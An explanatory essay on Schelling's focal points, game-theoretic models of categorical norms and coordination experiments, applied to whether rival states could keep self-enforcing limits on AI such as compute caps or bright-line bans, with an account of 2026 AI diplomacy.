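# Focal points and bright lines as foundations of self-enforcing limits on AI

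## What is a focal point, and when does a limit enforce itself?

During the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas on each other's troops, although no outside authority could have punished them for it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) thought that the form of the rule helped explain this. "No gas" is simple, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. Conceivable rules included allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side or only after a warning, and some of them might have been more even-handed than a complete ban. But enemies who cannot negotiate have to arrive at the same rule separately, and Schelling pointed out that a failed first attempt may spoil the chances of any limit.

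Rival states that want to limit artificial intelligence have a similar problem, since no court or police force has authority over them. Any limit they keep has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, given how the others would respond. "No gas" is a bright line, a limit that is either crossed or not, and all parties can recognize a crossing in the same way. A graded limit is a point on a continuous scale, such as the tonnage of a navy, the yield of a nuclear explosion or the number of computing operations used to make an AI model. Schelling's work suggests that bright lines are easier for rivals to keep. His reasons come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide.

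### Why the payoffs cannot settle the matter

In a coordination game, each party's best choice is to match what the others do. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a standard example, the stag hunt, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to be friendly or aggressive toward each other. The table shows the payoffs from Myerson's lecture notes on the article, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

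| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If player 1 expects player 2 to be friendly, being friendly yields 5 and being aggressive yields 4. If player 1 expects player 2 to be aggressive, being friendly yields 0 and being aggressive yields 2. The same holds for player 2. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both players are friendly and one where both are aggressive. Neither player can gain by changing course alone in either outcome. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

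Myerson rejects the prediction that sensible players will pick the outcome that is better for both. That prediction would rule out cases in which people are stuck in bad relationships only because each expects the worst of the other. If player 1 thinks the other will be friendly with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 5*p* from friendliness and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from aggression. Friendliness is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. If both players put the chance at one-half, both should be aggressive, although both would prefer to be friends.

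Something other than the payoffs therefore has to select the outcome. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. People converge on it because each expects the others to notice it and to expect the same. It can come from custom, geography, precedent or a suggestion that everyone has heard. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later tried to derive a single correct outcome for every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling replied that any such theory would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it, which makes the theory another focal point.

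A focal point can only select among outcomes that are already stable. Myerson notes that if a leader urges people toward a plan that some of them would gain by abandoning, they will abandon it. A limit on AI can therefore enforce itself only if keeping it is worthwhile for each state as long as the others keep it, and if the states expect the same limit of one another.

### Bargaining without words

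Schelling's first example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. It doesn't help the man to ask where the woman would go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will go. They need a place so obvious that "each will be sure that the other is sure" of it. Later theorists call this condition common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

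People are fairly good at coordinating without communicating. Schelling tried a set of puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to name heads or tails and won by matching a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When they had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or time given, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Most of them lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and Schelling suspected that this explained the choice of station. He also remarked that only people versed in mathematics would "naturally" meet at the center of gravity of an irregular area. What seems obvious depends on a person's background, so rivals with different histories may not recognize the same focal points.

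The puzzles closer to war give the players opposed interests. In one, two commanders each want as much ground as possible, and each must send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and also if they leave a gap, because a gap is unstable. A clear majority on both sides drew their line exactly along a river on the map. The 15 people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairs avoided a clash. The map also had several roads, but nothing singled one out.

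This is tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach terms through what they do and what they expect, with little or no talk. A retreat can also stop at the river. An army that has fallen back to the bank can expect the enemy to expect a stand there. If it gives up another mile, it has no other obvious place to hold, and the enemy has reason to keep pushing. Haggling over shares works the same way. A party that comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold there, but if it comes down to 49, it looks as if it will keep conceding. Schelling thought that "If not here, where?" is often the only argument for holding at a focal point.

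The result need not be fair. The commander whose side of the river is poorer still stops at the river. Myerson's notes give a starker example, in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 9, and each loses 1 if both claim it. The outcome is stable when one claims and the other defers, regardless of who claims. The person who defers gets nothing, but would lose 1 by claiming the asset too.

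Whoever frames the question can gain a good deal. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split. Numbers can be focal too, so bright lines and graded limits are not neatly separate. Schelling noted that long negotiations over complicated formulas tend to end in equal shares or round figures. Contributions to the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s were set at exactly 1 percent of national product, though that figure was negotiated and was also the one the United States had wanted. For agreements that rivals reach without full negotiation, Schelling concluded that the terms must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

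Schelling's main real-world example was the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and his *Arms and Influence* (1966) lists the restraints on both sides. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River, which divides North Korea from China. Its opponents did not bomb South Korea, including the vital port area of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan, and they fired on American ships only from shore batteries. Within these limits both sides fought as hard as they could. Schelling's explanation was that the two sides bargained mostly through deeds, which leave "little room for fine print". For example, a side can show that it is sending no aircraft over a river, but it can hardly show that it means to send a moderate number.

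Schelling called Korea the only modern instance of a large, open, limited war between East and West, and one war is weak evidence for a general rule. He claimed only that his puzzles help us know where to look for the terms of a limit, and did not think they made limits more likely to emerge in the next war.

### Repeated dealing and the meaning of cheating

In the stag hunt, nobody wants to betray a friendly partner. Arms races often look worse, and game theorists represent them with the prisoners' dilemma. In Myerson's version, two friendly players get 3 each and two aggressive players get 2 each, but if only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so a promise of restraint is worthless if they meet only once.

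Myerson then has the same two people play the prisoners' dilemma first and the stag hunt second. Suppose both follow the rule "be friendly until someone is aggressive, and then be aggressive". A player who cheats in the first game gets 5 instead of 3. But both players are then aggressive in the second game, so the cheater gets 2 there instead of 5. Cheating leaves the player 1 worse off overall, so restraint in the first game is stable, though it would not be if that game were played alone.

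The general result, called the folk theorem, is that patient players who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain many patterns of behavior. Each pattern holds because players expect an unjustified departure to move everyone to a pattern that is worse for the offender. Permanent hostility is also one of these patterns. Repetition thus turns the temptation to cheat into a problem of choosing among stable patterns, so the players again need a focal point.

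It also depends heavily on how the parties interpret "unjustified". Suppose two states agree to avoid "excessive" AI development, and one starts a project it considers modest. If the other considers the project excessive and retaliates, the first will see an unprovoked breach and retaliate in turn. Restraint collapses although neither state cheated by its own understanding of the rule. To prevent this, the parties have to agree on what counts as cheating, and each has to know that the other sees it the same way. Schelling argued from examples that differences in kind serve this purpose better than differences in degree, and later theorists have derived a similar conclusion from a formal model.

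Even the clearest line will fail if a party gains more than it loses by crossing it. In Myerson's second game, a player would gain by cheating if the loss were 1 instead of 3. A government that expected a lead in AI to settle its rivalry for good would see little future cooperation to lose, and clearer wording would not change that. The threat of a response also depends on the injured side finding out about the violation. This requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a limit.

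### AI diplomacy in late 2026

By early December 2026 the leading AI powers had agreed to talk, and several groups of countries and companies had issued declarations, but no binding limit on AI applied to both the United States and China. In July Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had written in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements between the two were "probably not possible right now". He recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security whatever the other does. Such measures need no enforcement, but they cannot stop a government from doing something it would forgo only if its rival also held back, and those are the cases for which states need limits.

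When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used only "artificial intelligence". Schelling had warned that a state may refuse even to discuss limits because it benefits from its rival's fear of an unlimited conflict. The agreement to set up a channel is at least evidence against such a refusal.

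On November 9 a wider group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and faster warnings about serious incidents. The developers among them also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, and support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That phrase has the same weakness as "some gas", because each signer can decide what is appropriate. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

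Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had not yet proposed a specific limit.

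This kind of talk can matter even when it binds nobody. In one of Schelling's examples, a passenger on a plane remarks that if he had to meet someone down there, he would go to the highest hill. If the plane then fails and he and another passenger parachute out separately, both will go to that hill, even if the other passenger thought the idea was stupid, because it is the only proposal either has heard. But the remark has to name a particular hill, and neither the September agreement nor the Paris Call specifies which act would count as a breach.

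Three kinds of limit could serve as focal points. The first is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Compute varies by degree, so defenders of a cap have to explain why it should be set at one figure and not slightly higher. The second is a ban on AI systems that operate beyond human control or improve themselves without human direction. This seems more like a difference in kind, provided that rivals could agree on when a system had crossed that line. The third is human control over weapons, especially over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese governments both made statements on that subject after their presidents met again in November.

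## Why is a category easier to enforce together than a quantity?

Schelling used puzzles and wartime examples to argue for differences in kind. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of punishment. One of their examples is the norm against chemical weapons, which depends on the type of weapon and not on the number of people killed. Governments presumably object to these weapons because of the death and misery they cause, so a rule based on the number of deaths would seem to serve the purpose better. They argue that the norm depends on the type of weapon because governments that have to punish together cannot rely on a number that each of them estimates privately.

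### Two witnesses and a number

Suppose the rule is that any government that kills more than 1 percent of its civilians will face sanctions. France and the United States each estimate the deaths in some country and, without consulting each other, decide whether to impose sanctions. Neither wants to impose them alone.

In the model, a breach occurs, and its size is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. Two witnesses each receive a private estimate of the size, which can be off by up to a fixed margin in either direction. They then choose simultaneously whether to sanction. Their payoffs depend only on these two choices, not on the size of the breach. The table shows one witness's payoffs in Hoffman and colleagues' example.

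| | Other witness sanctions | Other witness holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **This witness sanctions** | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| **This witness holds back** | *c* = 2 | *d* = 4 |

This is another coordination game. A witness should sanction if they put the chance that the other will join in above *p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*), which here is 4/6, or about 0.67. If they put it lower, they should hold back.

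Now suppose both witnesses plan to sanction whenever their estimate is above 1 percent, and one of them gets an estimate of almost exactly 1 percent. Errors are as likely to be high as low, so the other witness's estimate has a 50 percent chance of being above the threshold. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 from sanctioning and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 from holding back, so the witness holds back. The witness would also hold back with an estimate slightly above 1 percent, where the chance that the other witness will sanction is over one-half but still below the two-thirds needed to make sanctioning the better choice.

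The other witness can work this out too. If each expects the other to overlook breaches just above 1 percent, the real threshold is a little higher, and the same reasoning applies there. *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the work by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, gives a formula for the chance that the other witness's estimate is above the threshold. When *p* is two-thirds, the formula implies that each round of reasoning raises the threshold by about 0.37 times the largest possible error. The reasoning can always be repeated, so the threshold rises until neither witness sanctions anything.

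If *p* is below one-half, the threshold drifts the other way. Witnesses near it would rather sanction than risk being the only one to hold back, so it falls until they sanction everything. The threshold stays fixed only if *p* is exactly one-half. More accurate estimates make each step smaller, but they stop the drift only if they remove the error entirely.

The witnesses cannot solve this problem by agreeing to treat every estimate as "above" or "below", because each still has the more precise figure and knows when it is close to the threshold. For the same reason, two governments could not turn a computing cap into a bright line just by calling it one.

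### A breach that either happened or did not

Suppose instead that the rule forbids chemical weapons altogether. Each witness sends inspectors, who either find chemical residue or do not. In the example, a breach occurs with probability *q* = 0.2, and each inspection independently gives the wrong answer with probability 0.05.

Each witness gets a positive result in 23 percent of cases (19 percent from real breaches and 4 percent from false alarms), and both get one in about 18 percent. A witness with a positive result therefore puts the probability that the other has one too at 0.79. This is above the 0.67 threshold, so sanctioning is the better choice. After a negative result, the chance that the other has a positive one is only about 6 percent, so the witness does not sanction. This norm is therefore stable, even though the payoffs are the same as before.

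When the evidence is a number, a witness's confidence that the other will also enforce the norm rises smoothly and passes through 50 percent at the threshold. A category makes that confidence jump instead. In the residue example it goes from 6 percent to 79 percent, and the norm holds as long as *p*, the confidence a witness needs before enforcing it, lies between those values.

The size of that jump depends on how accurate the inspections are. If they were wrong 10 percent of the time, the figure of 0.79 would drop to 0.65 and the norm would fail at the same *p*. Rare breaches have a similar effect. If breaches occurred only 5 percent of the time and inspections still erred 5 percent of the time, false alarms would be as common as real detections, so a witness with a positive result would put the chance that the other witness also had one at 50 percent. A clear rule can therefore still fail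 because the evidence for a breach is poor. This could be a serious problem for a ban on rare and secret AI research.

### Changing the assumptions

Many quantities come in steps, and Hoffman and colleagues tried versions of the model with a limited number of harm levels. With ten levels and estimates that can be off by one level, a threshold norm is stable for any *p* between one-third and two-thirds. With 100 levels and errors of up to ten, the range narrows to about 0.48 to 0.52. A scale with a few wide steps can therefore work much like a category if witnesses rarely mistake one step for another.

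Hoffman and colleagues also replaced the even spread of harm with a bell curve. A witness with an unusually low estimate then has reason to think the other's is higher, so confidence that the other's is higher need not be 50 percent at the threshold. This allows one stable threshold, but the witnesses cannot choose its position, which depends on *p* and on the spread of harms and errors. If *p* is two-thirds and errors vary as much as harms do, the threshold lies about one standard deviation below the average harm, by the formula in Yoeli and colleagues. If the variance of the errors is a hundredth of the variance of the harms, it lies about six standard deviations below, where almost no case would fall. Even this threshold did not last in simulation.

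In the simulations, populations learn by trial and error. Successful strategies spread, and a few members try something at random. With an even spread of harm and *p* at two-thirds, the average threshold rose until nobody sanctioned, both in a typical run and on average over 500 runs. With ten levels of harm, the norm survived at *p* = 0.67 and unraveled at *p* = 0.8. So the result holds even if witnesses can't follow the whole chain of reasoning, as long as they notice which choices work better.

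Adding more witnesses does not make the threshold stable unless the payoffs happen to take particular values. Letting witnesses vary the size of the sanction does not make it stable either, although one other pattern can then be stable, in which sanctions rise linearly with the size of the breach. That would be a sliding scale of penalties rather than a cap.

The model adapts global games, an older theory of coordination among people who have slightly different information. A standard application is a bank run. If depositors all know exactly how strong the bank is, then for banks of middling strength it is stable either for everybody to withdraw or for nobody to. *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria* (Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier work showing that small private errors in depositors' information leave only one outcome, with a run whenever the bank is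 weaker than a certain level. In a bank run, the underlying quantity, the bank's strength, affects the payoffs, since withdrawing from a weak bank is more attractive. The model removes this connection, and without it the threshold is not stable.

### Do people unravel their own thresholds?

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested similar reasoning in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* with a game about coffee. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. They face a heavy penalty if they go to different places.

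Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot rule out that the colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the office is the safer choice. But then someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry about a colleague who arrives at 8:50, and so on back to the earliest possible time. The only completely safe strategy is never to have coffee. Two players who followed it with full confidence would each have kept $9.80 of a $10 bonus.

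Almost nobody played this way. Across three experiments with 802 people, around 90 percent of those who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When one member of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time. People's choices changed little over repeated rounds, and fewer than 4 percent recognized afterward that no arrival time was safe. The 680 participants recruited online kept $2.36 on average.

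This is evidence against complete unraveling. People may keep a numerical threshold for a long time but clash repeatedly near it. Expertise did not help much here, though government analysts might reason further than online participants do. University students on a course about AI and multi-agent systems kept 27 percent of their starting sum, compared with 24 percent for the online group.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, also found only a slight difference in behavior, smaller than the theory would suggest, between sessions in which everyone had the same information and sessions in which each participant had private information. Participants settled on thresholds even with private information, but the theory predicts thresholds there because global games tie payoffs to the underlying quantity.

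Yoeli and colleagues looked for signs of the model in people's moral judgments. They gave 501 people in the United States and Canada short stories, including one about a government that executes between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. In a control version, rumors of executions turn out to be unsubstantiated. The first execution raised ratings of moral wrongness by 1.38, and each additional one changed them by about zero. In a story about an attack on an island, population had a small effect. The attack raised support for defending the island by 1.06, and every extra thousand inhabitants raised it by another 0.04.

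In a second experiment, 578 people played for small sums. One player chose between a fair die and one biased in that player's favor, and participants could pay either to punish the player or to avoid the roll. The amount at stake affected how much they paid to protect themselves more than how much they paid to punish. This fits the prediction that people respond to quantities when they act for themselves and to categories when they punish. However, the punishers in this game had nobody to coordinate with, and readers of the story about the protesters knew the exact number of deaths. The experiments therefore suggest that people punish by category, but they don't suggest that the difficulty of coordinating is the reason.

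A simpler explanation is that categories are easier to notice, describe and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part but doubt that it is enough when the stakes are high and the parties think carefully. They cite the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when President Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons. But the United States may have had other reasons not to use gas, so we cannot use the case to decide between the two explanations.

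### When numbers hold

The model can account for the many numerical limits in law. The US Environmental Protection Agency sues companies when their emissions push pollution above a set level. It does not need another agency to join in, so it doesn't have to consider what anyone else measured. Hoffman and colleagues show the same thing with an observer deciding whether to take someone on as a partner. If large offenses are more common among bad partners, the observer can reject anyone whose estimated offense is above some threshold, because the observer's payoff depends on the partner's character and not on what other observers do.

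A numerical threshold also holds if everyone observes the quantity without error, or if the witnesses can commit themselves in advance. A government that has bound itself to impose sanctions at a certain figure cannot back out when a case is close, but rival states seldom have a way to bind themselves like this.

A threshold can also hold if larger breaches make sanctioning sufficiently more attractive, even to witnesses who still prefer not to sanction alone. But only one threshold can hold this way, and the payoffs determine where it is. If two governments agreed on a cap for AI training runs but were alarmed only by runs ten times larger than the cap, they would probably end up enforcing that higher level.

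### Two rivals and one training run

The model fits AI most directly when two powers act together against someone else. Suppose the United States and China both threaten to cut off any company in a third country that trains an AI model above a compute cap, and suppose their estimates of the compute used can be wrong by up to 20 percent of the cap. One government estimates a training run at 4 percent above the cap, and the other estimates it at 3 percent below. With the payoffs in the table, the first government thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the other's estimate is also above the cap. Its expected payoff is about 2.4 from sanctioning and 2.8 from holding back, so it does nothing, although it believes the company probably broke the rule. It would act only on an estimate at least 7 percent above the cap. If each government expected the other to wait for an estimate 7 percent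 above the cap, both would wait for one about 15 percent above.

A limit between the two powers themselves is different because if one breaks it, only the other can enforce it. Like the environmental agency, for which numbers work well, the injured state has no other enforcer to wait for. But its main sanction is to give up its own restraint, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the offender does next. The two states therefore face Myerson's stag hunt again, where a state should turn aggressive once it sees more than a one-third chance that its rival will.

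Suppose state A trains a model with 97 percent of the permitted compute. A knows this, but state B has only an estimate, which can again be off by up to 20 percent of the cap. B's estimate could be anywhere between 77 and 117 percent, with a 42.5 percent chance of being above the cap. If B treats any estimate above the cap as a breach, A's expected payoff is about 2.9 from continued restraint and 3.15 from abandoning it. A has kept the agreement but still has reason to abandon it, because B may think A broke it. If B's estimate is 104 percent, B will conclude that A probably broke the agreement and prepare to respond.

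B can anticipate A's fear and might then abandon its own restraint at an estimate slightly below the cap, which gives A reason to worry about even smaller runs. Unlike the cautious witnesses in the sanctions example, who tolerate larger and larger breaches, these nervous rivals treat smaller and smaller runs as breaches and end in the permanent hostility that is also possible in Myerson's game. With a yes-or-no line and monitoring that is wrong 5 percent of the time, A would see only a 5 percent chance of being wrongly accused. That is well below one-third, so A would have no reason to move first.

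A numerical limit could work better between real rivals than in the model, because a real state chooses how much compute to use, while chance determines the size of the breach in the model. If A stayed below 80 percent of the cap, B's estimate could never exceed 100 percent. The general theorem in Yoeli and colleagues allows a threshold to hold when beliefs jump from one side to the other, which would happen if every run were either far below or far above the cap. But the unused margin is valuable, and each state would be tempted to use a little more of it.

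Rivals also deal with each other for a long time. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (2018) shows that patient players who keep receiving private signals can both learn to take the action that suits the true situation, and lose very little while they learn. Two governments might come to agree about a training run in this way as evidence accumulated. But the result assumes that the players have time to learn the unknown fact, and AI developers may start another run before the governments have settled their views on the last one.

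### A measurement both sides accept

A public measurement could solve the problem without making anyone's private estimate more accurate. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they could commit to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations. They also imagine a norm among Harvard students of wearing flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer overlooking Harvard Square reads at least 95 degrees, so that no student has to guess what temperature the others feel.

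Such a reading is common knowledge. Dalkiran and colleagues prove that coordination does not require perfect common knowledge. Each party only has to believe with sufficiently high probability that the event has occurred, that the other believes this with sufficiently high probability, and so on. If each party has a 95 percent chance of hearing an announcement, and both hear it, their beliefs meet any required probability below 95 percent.

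Suppose an inspection body that both states accept announces that A's run used 98 percent of the permitted compute. B's estimate was 104 percent, but B now knows that A expects to be treated as compliant, and A knows that B knows this. The announced figure can be somewhat wrong and still coordinate the two states, because they need to act on the same number more than they need the correct one. But if errors were large or one-sided, a state might be repeatedly punished for runs below the cap, or repeatedly see its rival go unpunished for runs above it. That state would eventually have little reason to stay in the agreement.

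Private exchanges of information are less reliable. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) considers players who receive their own signals and also noisy information about what the other side has observed. When the signals are precise, several outcomes become stable again, and they differ in how much weight the players give to each kind of information. Governments that learned about each other's estimates through intelligence would therefore have to coordinate on how much to trust that intelligence. A joint measurement avoids this problem only if the two sides agree in advance who will count the operations and how, as the parties to inspected arms treaties have tried to do for weapons. If a government can reject the count after seeing the result, both sides must again rely on their own estimates.

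## Do people coordinate and judge by categories in experiments?

Economists have since repeated Schelling's informal puzzles under controlled conditions with money at stake. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied games in which two players win only if their answers match. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), the questions included "name a year" and "name a city in England". Many people who gave the first answer that came to mind chose their birth year or home town. When the experimenters offered money for matching an anonymous partner, most chose 1990, then the current year, and London.

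People can therefore set aside what stands out most to them and look for what a stranger would expect. But in these games neither player cared which answer they matched on, whereas two states choosing a limit usually do. Schelling thought they could still coordinate, since the commander on the poorer side of the river has no better place to stop. Experiments only partly support this claim.

### When each side prefers a different answer

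Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested focal points in 2008 with a game about two Chicago skyscrapers. The instructions, in their *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, asked people to imagine playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. Each player chose either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street, and both scored only if they chose the same one. According to a later review, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower when each building was worth 100 to both players, so two random players had an 82 percent chance of choosing the same building. The experimenters then made one building worth 101 to one player and the other building worth 101 to the other player. Only about 60 percent now chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of a match fell to 52 percent,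 close to the 50 percent that tossing coins would give.

Nobody received money in that pilot, so Crawford and colleagues also ran paid games with two options called X and Y. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Player 1 choosing X | Player 2 choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
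| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Most players failed to match because they chose the option that paid the other player more when ten cents was at stake, and the option that paid themselves more when a dollar or more was at stake.

Crawford and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player reasons a limited number of steps, starting from a naive player who leans toward the option that pays them more. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 52 percent chance that player 2 will choose X, which pays player 2 more. If the bonus is ten cents, player 1 can expect $2.60 from X and $2.45 from Y, and so chooses X. If the bonus is a dollar, the expected payoff from Y rises to $2.88, and player 1 chooses Y. If player 2 reasons the same way, the two choose different options in both cases.

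*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a later study in which tripling the payoffs did not improve coordination between players with opposed preferences, though larger stakes helped when their interests were the same.

The evidence supports Schelling more when the game looks more like his map. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni and colleagues also describe, two players saw a grid with two discs worth money, one closer to each player. Without communicating, each chose which discs to claim, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the closer one. Pairs earned about 65 percent of the available money, compared with 49 percent when the layout didn't suggest a particular division. But when the discs were worth 10 and 1, an obvious division hardly helped. Pairs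 earned 37 percent with one and 35 percent without.

These results matter for AI because one rival may be ahead. Suppose two states would both prefer some limit to an unrestrained race. The leader might want every state to freeze its capabilities, which would preserve its lead, while the follower might want a common ceiling, which would let it catch up. Even if both rules were clear, the states could fail to settle on either one.

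Unequal payoffs seem to hinder coordination less than disagreement over which rule to have. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game in which the same player got more wherever the two coordinated. Even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, players coordinated more often than when each preferred a different outcome. A follower might therefore accept a limit that preserves the leader's advantage, if it still prefers that limit to a race and sees no rival proposal to hold out for.

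A state might also get its preferred limit by proposing it first. In another experiment in the review, two players who coordinated earned 600 and 200 points, and each preferred the outcome that gave them 600. One player's preferred outcome occurred in 19 percent of games without communication and in 96 percent when only that player could send a non-binding message. When both players can send messages, each can press for their own preferred outcome, and communication works less well in such games.

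Players in a disc game claimed the closer disc less often when they knew only their own payoffs than when they knew that their interests conflicted. This is discouraging for AI limits, because governments may not know how much their rivals would lose from a limit.

### Bargaining in the open

Governments can usually talk before they agree. Schelling argued that focal points would still matter, because negotiators with a deadline may reach a last moment when each must decide without hearing from the other. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 144 students in one set of sessions and 168 in another at the University of East Anglia. Pairs had 90 seconds to divide discs on a screen. They could see each other's claims and change their own at any time, but they got nothing if they still claimed the same disc at the end.

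When the discs were worth £5 each, the players in nearly every pair took one each. When they were worth £5 and £6, about 97 percent of pairs still reached an agreement, and the layout influenced who got the £6 disc. In the first group, 58 percent of pairs chose the division in which each player took the closer disc, and 39 percent chose the reverse. In the second group, the figures were 69 and 27 percent. With discs worth £8 and £3, nearly a quarter of pairs ended with nothing, and the layout had no clear effect on who got more.

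The students cared more about money than about the layout. In one game, each player had a £5 disc nearby and a £1 disc lay halfway between them. They could have left the £1 alone and earned £5 each, but fewer than 10 percent did. Most pairs took all the money and divided it as evenly as they could.

This weakens the case for bright lines in formal negotiations, since people who can talk seem able to settle on amounts without an obvious place to stop. But the students only had to reach a deal, and the computer enforced it. Rival states also have to judge later, from imperfect evidence, whether the other side is keeping the deal, which the experiment did not test.

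The students in this study earned £15 on average, and it is hard to say how far their behavior carries over to governments. Governments may coordinate better because they usually decide in groups. In a 2019 experiment, teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when payoffs differed little. Cultural differences between governments may make coordination harder. When experimenters highlighted an unequal outcome, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose it, while Americans responded more strongly to a highlighted equal outcome.

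### Numbers that mark a danger

Games about climate change provide the best evidence that a number can help people cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied players who would rather leave emission cuts to others but all suffer if emissions cross a dangerous threshold. When players knew where the threshold was, they almost always cooperated to avoid crossing it, even when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. When they did not know where it was, cooperation collapsed.

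For example, suppose each of ten countries can cut emissions by up to 20 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 15 if the total cut is below 100. If nine countries cut 10 units each, the tenth should do the same, because it pays 10 to avoid losing 15. If the others cut nothing, it should cut nothing either, because it cannot reach 100 alone. This is a coordination game with a good outcome and a bad one, like the stag hunt.

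If the required total could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, each extra unit of cuts in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth 1.5 to the ten countries together but only 0.15 to the country that pays 1 for it. Each country therefore leaves the cut to the others, and the coordination game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. If the range were only 10 units wide, an extra unit would be worth 1.5 to the country making it, and cooperation would be stable again. With these numbers, cooperation stops being stable when the range is wider than 15 units.

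Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found that behavior changed sharply around it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reported similar results from a separate experiment. Every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, and groups did especially badly when they did not even know how likely the different values were.

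So a point on a continuous scale can anchor cooperation as well as a category can, if the danger jumps at that point and the parties know it. In the climate games, everyone's payoff drops suddenly at the threshold, which gives each player a reason to stay on the safe side of it. By contrast, the thresholds in Hoffman and colleagues' model unravel because the witnesses' payoffs do not depend on the size of the breach.

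Governments cannot create such a jump by announcing a number. In 2009 they agreed on 2 degrees Celsius as the limit for global warming but relied on voluntary cuts to stay below it. They began to consider 1.5 degrees the following year, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both figures. A compute cap would resemble the known threshold in the experiments only if governments could say, within a narrow range, how much computing makes a model dangerous. Even then, an AI developer might gain a military or commercial lead by approaching that amount, while players in the climate games could gain only by spending less on cuts.

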